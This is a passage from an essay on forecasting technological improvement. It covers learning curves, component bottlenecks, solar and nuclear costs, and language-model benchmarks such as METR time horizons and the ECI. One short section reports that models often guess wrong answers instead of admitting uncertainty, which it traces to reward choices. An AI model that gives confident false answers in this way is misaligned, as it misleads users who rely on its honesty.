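where t is the number of attempts. Progress slows because a cheap component is hard to beat. The exact average cost after t attempts, starting from a cost of 1, is 1/(1 + t). Nine attempts bring it down to a tenth, but the next tenfold fall takes another 90.

Links make success rarer still, because several draws have to come out well together. When a component with no links is down to a tenth of its maximum cost, an attempt has a 10% chance of success. For a cluster of three components that are each down to a tenth, the chance is 0.45%, or about one in 220. If every cluster contains d components, the cost in the long run follows a power law:

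cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of one component, and it is 1 in the example above. This relation is Wright's law with attempts in place of cumulative production. When γ is 1, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by 50% if d is 1, 29% if d is 2, 21% if d is 3 and 16% if d is 4. The costs of real technologies often fall by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production.

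In most real designs, some components affect more of the machine than others. For example, in a machine with a case, a motor and a controller, changing the case might affect nothing else, while changing the motor also affects the case, and changing the controller affects both other parts. Engineers can make the case cheaper by itself, but to make the controller cheaper they have to find a better combination of all three parts. In the long run, the controller makes up nearly all of the remaining cost, and the cost of the machine falls by only 21% per doubling. More work on the case does not change this rate, but redesigning the controller so that it no longer affects the case would raise it to 29%.

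In general, the easiest way to improve a component is through the smallest cluster that contains it. The bottleneck is the component whose smallest cluster is largest. The size of that cluster, which McNerney and colleagues call the design complexity, replaces d in the formula.

A single bottleneck also makes progress erratic. In their simulations, the cost of such a technology stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply whenever an attempt improved the bottleneck. With several equally bad components, progress was much smoother. This may partly explain why Sood and colleagues found so many steps in their data. A few flat years are therefore weak evidence that a technology with one bad bottleneck has stopped improving for good.

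The model gives some support to the argument from immaturity, because attempts succeed more often at the beginning. But progress in the model depends on how many things people have tried, not how many years have passed. McNerney and colleagues also assume that the cost of every component can fall towards zero, which the weight of the rocket belt's fuel could not do. Their model therefore can't show whether a real technology has room to improve.

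Real engineers do better than the random guessing the model assumes, and they can redesign the links between components, which the model keeps fixed. McNerney and colleagues suggest testing the model by comparing engineers' diagrams of these links in different technologies with how fast those technologies have improved. But γ, the difficulty of improving individual components, also affects the rate, and nobody has a good way to measure it separately.

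### Why solar modules got cheaper and reactors did not

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, built a formula for the cost of a solar module and worked out how much each quantity in it had contributed to the fall in cost. The biggest contribution at the level of the device came from conversion efficiency, the share of sunlight that a module turns into electricity, according to MIT News. It matters because buyers pay for power, not area:

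cost per watt = cost per square metre ÷ watts per square metre

A square metre of solar module in full sun receives about 1,000 watts. If it costs $100 and is 10% efficient, it produces 100 watts at $1 per watt. At 15% efficiency and the same cost, it produces 150 watts at 67 cents per watt.

Efficiency can't explain most of the fall in solar module prices since the 1950s, though. The first practical solar cell, in 1954, was about 6% efficient. Even a perfect cell would produce only about 17 times as much power from the same area, whereas the price of modules fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013. The rest had to come from making each square metre more cheaply, for example with less silicon and in bigger factories. Solar modules improved so much partly because there were many ways to improve them, and progress didn't depend on any single one.

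Kavlak and colleagues also found that government policies to expand the market played a critical role. This supports the view that buying more of a technology helps to make it cheaper, which the correlation behind Wright's law can't establish. It is still hard to know how much companies would have done without the policies.

In nuclear power, costs seem to have risen with experience. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) covers five decades of American plants and finds that later plants of a given design cost more than the first, contrary to what engineers expected. In *Nuclear Power*, a review of the study, Van Doren reports that construction costs more than doubled with each doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity. Van Doren identifies the problem as builders becoming less productive at putting materials such as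 steel and concrete in place.

More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from things outside the standard reactor equipment, such as supervising workers, so the main bottleneck was not the reactor itself. A better reactor design does little to reduce those costs unless it also makes the plant easier to build. Eash-Gates and colleagues suggest better materials and more automation for the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor.

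In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt (2020) argue more generally that technologies get cheaper faster when their design is simple and every unit is the same than when the design is complex and builders must adapt it to each site. Solar modules are an extreme example of the first kind and nuclear plants of the second. A manufacturer that makes thousands of identical modules a day can try a change and see the result within weeks, but the builder of a nuclear plant may wait ten years for the result of a change.

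This fits well with the model of linked components, but Malhotra and Schmidt already knew which technologies had become cheaper. Ratings made in advance would be better evidence. The method for geothermal power described earlier uses the same two scales, and it did fairly well in its one small test.

### Predicting improvement from patents

Singh and colleagues avoid the need to understand a technology's components at all. They estimated their 1,757 improvement rates from the network of citations between patents. A patent is central if it lies on many of the paths that connect earlier inventions to later ones. They scored each patent's centrality from 0 to 1 by comparing it with randomly rearranged versions of the network. If X is the average score for a technology's patents, the estimated rate is

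improvement rate ≈ e^(6.22X − 4.97)

before a statistical correction that raises all the estimates somewhat. An average score of 0.5 gives about 15% a year, and 0.6 gives about 29%.

A plausible reason this works is that technologies with central patents can benefit more from progress elsewhere, much as aeroplanes benefited from engines developed for cars. If so, a forecaster should worry less about a bottleneck when people in other industries are also working on it.

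Individual estimates can be badly wrong. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists measured rates of improvement beside estimates from an earlier version of the method, for the 30 technologies that researchers used to build it. Half of the estimates are off by a factor of about 1.5 or more, and nine are off by more than a factor of two. For solar power, the estimate was 16.1% a year and the measured rate was 9.5%. Over ten years, the estimated rate would produce a fivefold improvement and the measured rate a 2.6-fold one. For electronic computation, the estimate was 102% a year and the measured rate was 33%.

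The highest estimates are the least trustworthy. None of the 30 technologies had a measured rate above about 65% a year, so the top estimate, 228.8%, comes from applying the formula far outside the data behind it. The method is more useful for sorting technologies into fast and slow than for forecasting any one of them.

### When improvement takes more and more research

A technology may be improving steadily only because more people work on it every year. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine. It calculated that research effort across the American economy has to double every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

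This is a serious objection to extrapolating a trend, because the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population forever. But when their number levels off, progress may slow rather than stop. Chip density doubled about every two years over the four decades or so that Bloom and colleagues studied, or about 21 times. If the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold over that time, each one took about 14% more work than the one before. With a fixed number of researchers, the next five doublings would take about 15 years instead of ten.

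McNerney and colleagues' model leads to the same problem. If each doubling of the total number of attempts cuts the cost by 21%, that total has to grow by about 37% a year for the cost to keep falling by 10% a year.

Singh and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from Magee and others, who found that technologies kept improving exponentially even when patent counts did not grow exponentially. However, patents are a rough measure of effort, because a company can spend far more on research without filing more of them. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by research spending, adjusted for researchers' wages, which is closer to what a forecaster wants to know.

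A technology's immaturity can support a forecast of improvement when few people have worked on it so far. Increasing the number of researchers from 100 to 1,000 is much easier than from 100,000 to a million, so a small field can sustain a fast trend for longer by hiring, if it has the funding.

### Is one working path enough?

Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that it is usually a mistake to reject a technology because one step in it looks impossible, as critics often do. Engineers may find another way to do the step or avoid it altogether, and the technology needs only one path to work. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making material for an atomic bomb, all of which faced formidable obstacles, but not all of them had to succeed. One of Gwern's examples is self-driving cars, which can use many different kinds of sensor. Waymo's remote staff are another way around a difficult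 step.

The arithmetic can be very favourable. If there are five independent paths to a goal and each has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

But paths are often not independent. Suppose all five need the same light engine, there is a 30% chance that anyone will build it in time, and each path's 20% chance applies only if someone does. The chance of reaching the goal is then 30% of 67%, or about 20%. Adding more paths that need the same engine cannot raise it above 30%.

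Gwern accepts that some bottlenecks are like this and compares two proposed ways of producing a human genome with many chosen traits. Iterated embryo selection would breed many generations of cells in the laboratory. It depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there is probably only one effective procedure for that. Genome synthesis would build the DNA from scratch, which chemists can do by several methods. Gwern therefore bets on synthesis, although embryo selection had a large head start.

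Evans is less willing to count on paths that nobody has found. He writes that hoping for something new, without knowing what or when, "is not a plan". That is good advice for an investor or an engineer deciding what to work on now, but a forecaster can't give unknown remedies a probability of zero, since they do sometimes turn up. The probability depends on how often they turn up in comparable cases. Five times in a row, chip makers found a replacement for a manufacturing method that had stopped improving, so it would have been reasonable to expect another. For the rocket belt, nobody found a replacement in decades for its heavy fuel that kept it a rocket.

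A technology's youth is relevant if it means many approaches remain untried. The forecaster should be able to name at least a few of them, though, because if people have tried only a few approaches, there may be only a few to try.

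## Language models: which measures have improved and which have not

In March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4, then the strongest language model, could do about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person four minutes. By February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do about half of those that take twelve hours. These durations are the models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced the measure in 2025, and its graph of time horizons has become the best-known evidence that language models are improving exponentially.

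A forecaster can't tell from the graph whether a particular flaw in today's models will go away. METR's original tasks are mostly software problems that a computer program can grade. A model can get much better at those tasks and still make up facts or misread pictures.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, first timed people with the relevant expertise on tasks. Where METR has good timings, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. METR (2026) explains in a note on its statistics that each model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

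METR then fits a logistic curve for each model. If p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes,

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A larger β means that the model's chances fall faster as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so

50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.4, which means that each doubling of a task's length cut the odds of success by about a third. Extending the curve gives a 95% horizon of about two minutes.

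The curve for Opus 4.5 was unusually flat, and METR has too few very short tasks to check a figure like that. But the example supports the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's complaint, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that 50% is a low bar because the main problem with these systems is reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* partly answers him by reporting that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. The tasks that models complete fairly reliably are therefore getting longer about as fast as those they complete half the time, though from a much lower starting point.

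OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on each task.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for some well-known models:

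| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated the trend again. The doubling time since 2019 was similar, at 196 days, or about 3.6-fold growth a year. Starting the trend in 2023 gave 131 days (about sevenfold a year), and starting it in 2024 gave 89 days (about 17-fold). The old tasks had given 109 days since 2024 (about tenfold), so the choice of tasks affects the estimate considerably.

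The human timings affect the estimated time horizons more than they affect the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

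If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would change if the percentage error in its estimates were different for long tasks, for instance because stronger people had attempted the harder ones. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test that.

### Why the graph ended in May 2026

The last point on the original graph is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026 at about 16 hours. At the same time, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and the newest models were failing very few.

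METR's progress report for February 2026 already described the enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated". Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had usable human timings for just five of those. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued in April that METR needed tasks that take between 16 hours and five days. It also mentioned a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line biology toolkit, a job that Epoch AI thought would take an engineer weeks.

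The graph stopped because METR ran out of hard tasks, so its end isn't evidence that the models had stopped improving. In November METR published a replacement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially and puts the doubling time on the original graph at four months.

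The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are new, so nobody knows yet how fast models are improving at them.

METR has also tried measuring progress in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this measure, the "expenditure horizon", as the budget at which an AI and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget.

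The first test was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress, as their apparent gains were random noise. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300, compared with close to zero for the older models. That is still far less than the human effort in these contests has cost.

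### An S-curve fitted to the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fitted curve's turning point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper.

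A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. METR's original estimates for the leading models released just before and after that June were 94 and 109 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must have been between three and four hours.

METR had also considered S-curves and thought they fit poorly. The disagreement comes largely from how the two groups measure error. Ge and colleagues chose the curve with the smallest squared error in minutes, while METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of half a minute instead of about five. That tenfold error is large on a logarithmic scale, but in minutes it counts no more than a 3% error for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and a slight bend among those can make the fitted curve level off. A fit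 to logarithms gives the early models as much weight as the late ones, which favours a straight line if growth was steady for most of the period.

Logarithms suit these data better, because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5.1 Codex Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes. The S-curve's root-mean-square error across the 15 estimates was only about five minutes, a much closer fit than the accuracy of the estimates justifies. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two kinds of fit in this way is unfair. They present their curve as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, which they say is also plausible.

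Their second model is more interesting, because it gives a reason for a plateau. It multiplies a model's base ability, b, by a factor that depends on its ability to reason, r:

time horizon = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

The two γs are constants, and r is zero for a model without training in reasoning. Both b and r follow S-curves over time. While both are growing fast, their percentage gains compound. If base ability grows by 30% in a year and the reasoning factor by 40%, the time horizon grows by 82%. Once one flattens, the other can keep the time horizon rising for a while, and its curve can look exponential even though neither part is. Ge and colleagues put the turning point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026.

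Ge and colleagues argue that the fast gains in reasoning models might soon tail off. Technologies tend to grow very quickly when they are new, they write, and companies had been training models to reason for little more than a year, so fast gains were to be expected. Other people predict years of improvement for the same reason, that reasoning models are new. We can't tell from a technology's age how close it is to its limit, and we rarely can from early data, so the newness of reasoning models doesn't settle which forecast is right.

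Newer models soon passed the first curve's ceiling. Before the paper came out, METR had published an estimated horizon of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the paper's 15 models. GPT-5.2 followed at about six hours, Opus 4.6 at about twelve and Mythos at about sixteen. METR measured the last three with its enlarged set of tasks, which tends to give recent models longer horizons, and the margins of error are wide. Even so, the low end of the range for Opus 4.6 was five hours.

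The second model is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's until July 2026, two months after the original graph ended. But OpenAI has since published figures that bear on the base half of it. They measure perplexity, which is a language model's uncertainty about the next piece of a text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of ten is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely options. OpenAI measures perplexity before it trains the language model to reason.

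Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Ge and colleagues were therefore right that base models had stalled, at least at OpenAI. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 the gain was huge. Ord suspects that the shape of the perplexity graph is partly an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

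A single S-curve can't flatten and then rise steeply again, so the model would need a new curve for whatever OpenAI changed. Chip makers' progress also came in successive waves. Ge and colleagues had allowed for this when they wrote that progress would plateau unless there were more breakthroughs, but their formula couldn't predict one.

### Equal multiples are not equal gains

On METR's graph, a jump from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is as high as a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests whether the two jumps are equally hard, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

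METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve fitted to the data. Their fuller model also estimated each task's individual difficulty from the systems that had solved it. The curve was mostly close to a straight line but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was on average hardly any harder for AI than one that takes three. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours.

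To check that the bend was real, they fitted the curve to some families of tasks and used it to predict the results on others. Its predictions were more accurate than the straight-line version's on all twelve measures, mostly because they were better for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

This is a bigger problem for the hours on METR's graph than for the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, their graph was almost identical to METR's. The steady climb is therefore a good record of growing ability on these tasks, even where the labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

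They add that nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks METR had. If there were another flat stretch between a day and a week, a small gain in ability could look like a large one, while a steep stretch could make steady progress look like a plateau.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI has this problem. To say that AI progress is speeding up or stalling, a forecaster needs a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI. A forecaster can still say which of two models is better and predict when a model will pass a particular test, because neither requires equal steps.

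### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The main alternative to time horizons is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into a single scale. It estimates the tests' difficulty and the models' ability together, much as Nguyen and Fithian did. It can therefore include many kinds of test, but a point on its scale doesn't correspond to anything as familiar as an hour of work.

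Steady progress on the ECI is consistent with exponential growth on METR's graph if each extra ECI point multiplies the time horizon by the same amount. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used a relation of this kind. Across 14 reasoning models, general scores similar to the ECI explained about 98% of the variation in time horizons. In April 2026 Donahue used this relation to forecast a time horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos, and METR's estimate a month later was about the same. The match is encouraging, but METR's estimates were so imprecise by then that it was not a very demanding test.

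Both measures also show faster progress from around the beginning of 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the enlarged set of tasks, the ECI began to rise roughly twice as fast at about that time.

There may have been a second acceleration. The scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this version of the index, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the analysis. Marcus notes that Mythos was not far off the existing trend on the public ECI.

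### Real work

METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists ways in which they are unrealistic, most of which METR had already pointed out. A program marks the answers, no other people or agents interfere, and mistakes along the way rarely have consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers.

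Data from inside AI companies now make it possible to check that conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula converts these figures into 50% time horizons of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The conversion is rough, since it uses only two groups of tasks at each date, but it implies a doubling time of about five months. So the agents' time horizon on real research was far shorter than METR's graph suggests, but it grew at a similar rate. Witkin is right that a forecaster shouldn't read the hours on the graph as hours of office work, but the graph's growth rate seems to be a better guide to real work, at least at this one company.

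Naam (2026) is more pessimistic in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which looks at 80% success instead of 50%. For the same models, time horizons inferred from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

These are serious discrepancies, but an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons other than length. Suppose an agent can't do a quarter of the tasks in an office because it lacks permission to use some system. Its success rate can't exceed 75% however capable it becomes, so it has no 80% horizon. Those failures matter as much as any others to someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, but they are a poor guide to how fast the models themselves are improving.

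Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a new model, 35% at launching it, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A forecast based only on the average could be badly wrong about any one of these tasks.

### Which flaws have shrunk

People often defend a young technology by saying that its flaws will go away as it matures. To test this for language models, a forecaster needs to measure the same flaw in the same way in older and newer models.

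One flaw with such a record is guessing. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, has a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, which counts how often a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted that it didn't know:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

In November 2025 the rate was 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 58% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By October 2026 it had fallen to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but it was still 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59% in November 2026. The technology was equally young at all three companies, so its youth can't explain why the rate fell sharply for Google's models and only slightly for Anthropic's.

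A more likely explanation is how each company trained its models. If a model gets one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a refusal, it should always guess, since even a 10% chance of being right is better than none. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Companies have known this for years, so a forecast of how often models will guess depends mostly on what companies will choose to reward. They may hesitate to penalize wrong answers because a model that often refuses to answer is annoying to use.

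The guessing rate can also hide an improvement. If one model answers 40 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses on half of the rest, it gives 30 wrong answers. A newer model that answers 70 correctly gives only 15 wrong answers at the same guessing rate. Users will see fewer false answers, but they have no more reason to trust the newer model when a question is too hard for it.

Inconsistency is another common complaint. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer each question and its close variants correctly on every try.

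We would expect a gap like that if many of the mistakes are random. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, will get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time. At 99% accuracy, that rises to 95%. So this kind of consistency should improve along with ordinary accuracy, although it will lag behind. The trend in METR's 80% horizons supports this for software tasks.

Visual perception seems harder to improve. Perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test. Giving the models more time to reason, which is behind much of the recent progress on other tasks, helped far less with pictures than with text. This may be because a model that misreads a picture at the start then reasons from that mistake. The test is too new to show whether perception is improving more slowly than other skills.

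Image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, have a much longer record. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier give the wrong name. Researchers have worked on the problem ever since. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, a well-known defence that Madry and colleagues published in 2017 gets about 44% of the pictures right under a standard attack. Bartoldson and colleagues raised that to about 74% in 2024 (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*). Without an attack, the best classifiers get almost every picture right.

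The flaw has therefore shrunk a lot, but more than ten years of work haven't removed it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that existing methods would level off at about 90%, even with far more data and computing power. People also reach only about 90%, because an attack sometimes changes a picture until it no longer looks like the original object. So there is less room for improvement than it seems, though progress toward that limit has been slow.

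Classifiers improved much faster on pictures that were unusual by accident. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford and colleagues at OpenAI compared their new model, CLIP, with an older classifier. Both scored about 76% on the standard ImageNet test. On natural photographs that researchers had picked because older classifiers got them wrong, the older model scored 3% and CLIP scored 77%. CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned pictures, so it had probably seen far more of the ways an object can look odd.

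More data helps less against an attacker, who can search for the remaining mistakes. A classifier that is wrong about one picture in a thousand works well for sorting holiday photographs, but an attacker needs to find only that one picture. Likewise, past results are good evidence that language models will misunderstand fewer honest requests, but they don't show that the models will soon resist people trying to trick them.

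On tasks without an adversary, progress depends heavily on whether a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the results. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. METR's staff had to read the tests of AI that models proposed to find out that none was useful, and a company would need a great many such judgments to train a model to write better ones.

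## Language models: what drives progress and what could slow it

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and researchers call their average error on new text the loss. The loss falls in a very regular way as companies use more computing power for training. Some of it can never go away, because nobody could guess every word of a text in advance. The rest, the avoidable loss, follows a scaling law:

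avoidable loss ∝ C^(−a)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a at 0.093 in small models, while Hoffmann and colleagues had found 0.154 in 2022. Ten times as much computing power therefore cuts the avoidable loss by 19% to 30%, and halving it takes between 90 and 1,700 times as much.

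Scaling laws let a forecaster answer three of the four bottleneck questions. A lack of computing power has held the models back, the laws have held over many orders of magnitude, and each increase in computing power brings a measurable gain. These answers don't depend on how young the technology is. The remaining question is what will hold the models back when computing power can no longer grow so fast.

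### Chips, money and electricity

Companies have increased the computing power used to train their leading language models about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Most of the increase came from spending on training, which has grown 3.5-fold a year. The rest came from chips, which have delivered about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar each year as the year before.

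Some of the growth in computing power came from longer training runs, and that source of growth will probably end first. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027 (90% confidence interval 2025 to 2029). A company planning a longer run would usually do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, computing power will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

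The supply of chips could also slow progress. The AI chips sold each quarter have about 2.5 times the computing power of those sold a year earlier, down from sixfold growth in 2023. The leading companies have increased their computing power faster than this by taking a bigger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power. If they have 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. Soon after that, they could grow only as fast as the total.

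The total can't keep growing like this for long either, because of the cost. Spending on AI chips and data centres was heading for nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies can't increase their share any further, quadrupling their computing power every year would mean more than doubling this spending annually. Spending that starts at 1% of the economy and doubles every year would equal the whole economy in under seven years. So growth has to slow within a few years unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows no slowdown in the companies' accounts yet, with Anthropic's spending on computing still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

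Electricity constraints suggest a similar date. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that tripled every year until the end of 2030, OpenAI alone would need about 460 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity use of the United States. OpenAI itself forecasts slightly slower growth, to more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and local opposition can stop it altogether. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from The Economist showing that at least 20 American projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

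In 2024 Epoch AI studied most of these constraints in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030, and that electricity and chips would be the tightest constraints. The main doubt was whether companies would invest hundreds of billions of dollars, and they have.

The estimate has held up well so far. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of a few years ago. Running at 40% of its peak speed for nine months, it could do about 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations. Reaching the 2024 estimate by the end of 2030 would take 14 times as many operations, which means a little less than doubling every year.

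But the study did not imply that fivefold growth could last through 2030. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If training runs grew fivefold a year from there, they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations in the first half of 2029. Companies have published little about their training runs since 2024, so there have probably been larger ones already, which would make that date earlier.

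### Text

Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best way to use more computing power is to enlarge the model and its training text by the same factor. If computing power grows fivefold a year, the text has to grow about 2.2-fold a year (the square root of five). Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 2024. Epoch AI estimated the stock of good text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected companies to use it up between 2026 and 2032, according to Longterm Wiki. A training set that started at Llama's 15 trillion tokens and grew 2.2-fold a year would reach 300 trillion in 2028.

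Companies can partly get around the limited supply of text, for instance by using the same text several times. They also train models on problems written for that purpose, which AI can help write. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering existing text better is a one-time gain, but that companies could keep producing more of these problems. The problems are easiest to produce where a program can check the answers. So a shortage of text would probably slow progress in coding and mathematics less than in work that needs judgement, where the models are already weaker.

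### Is the field full of easy gains?

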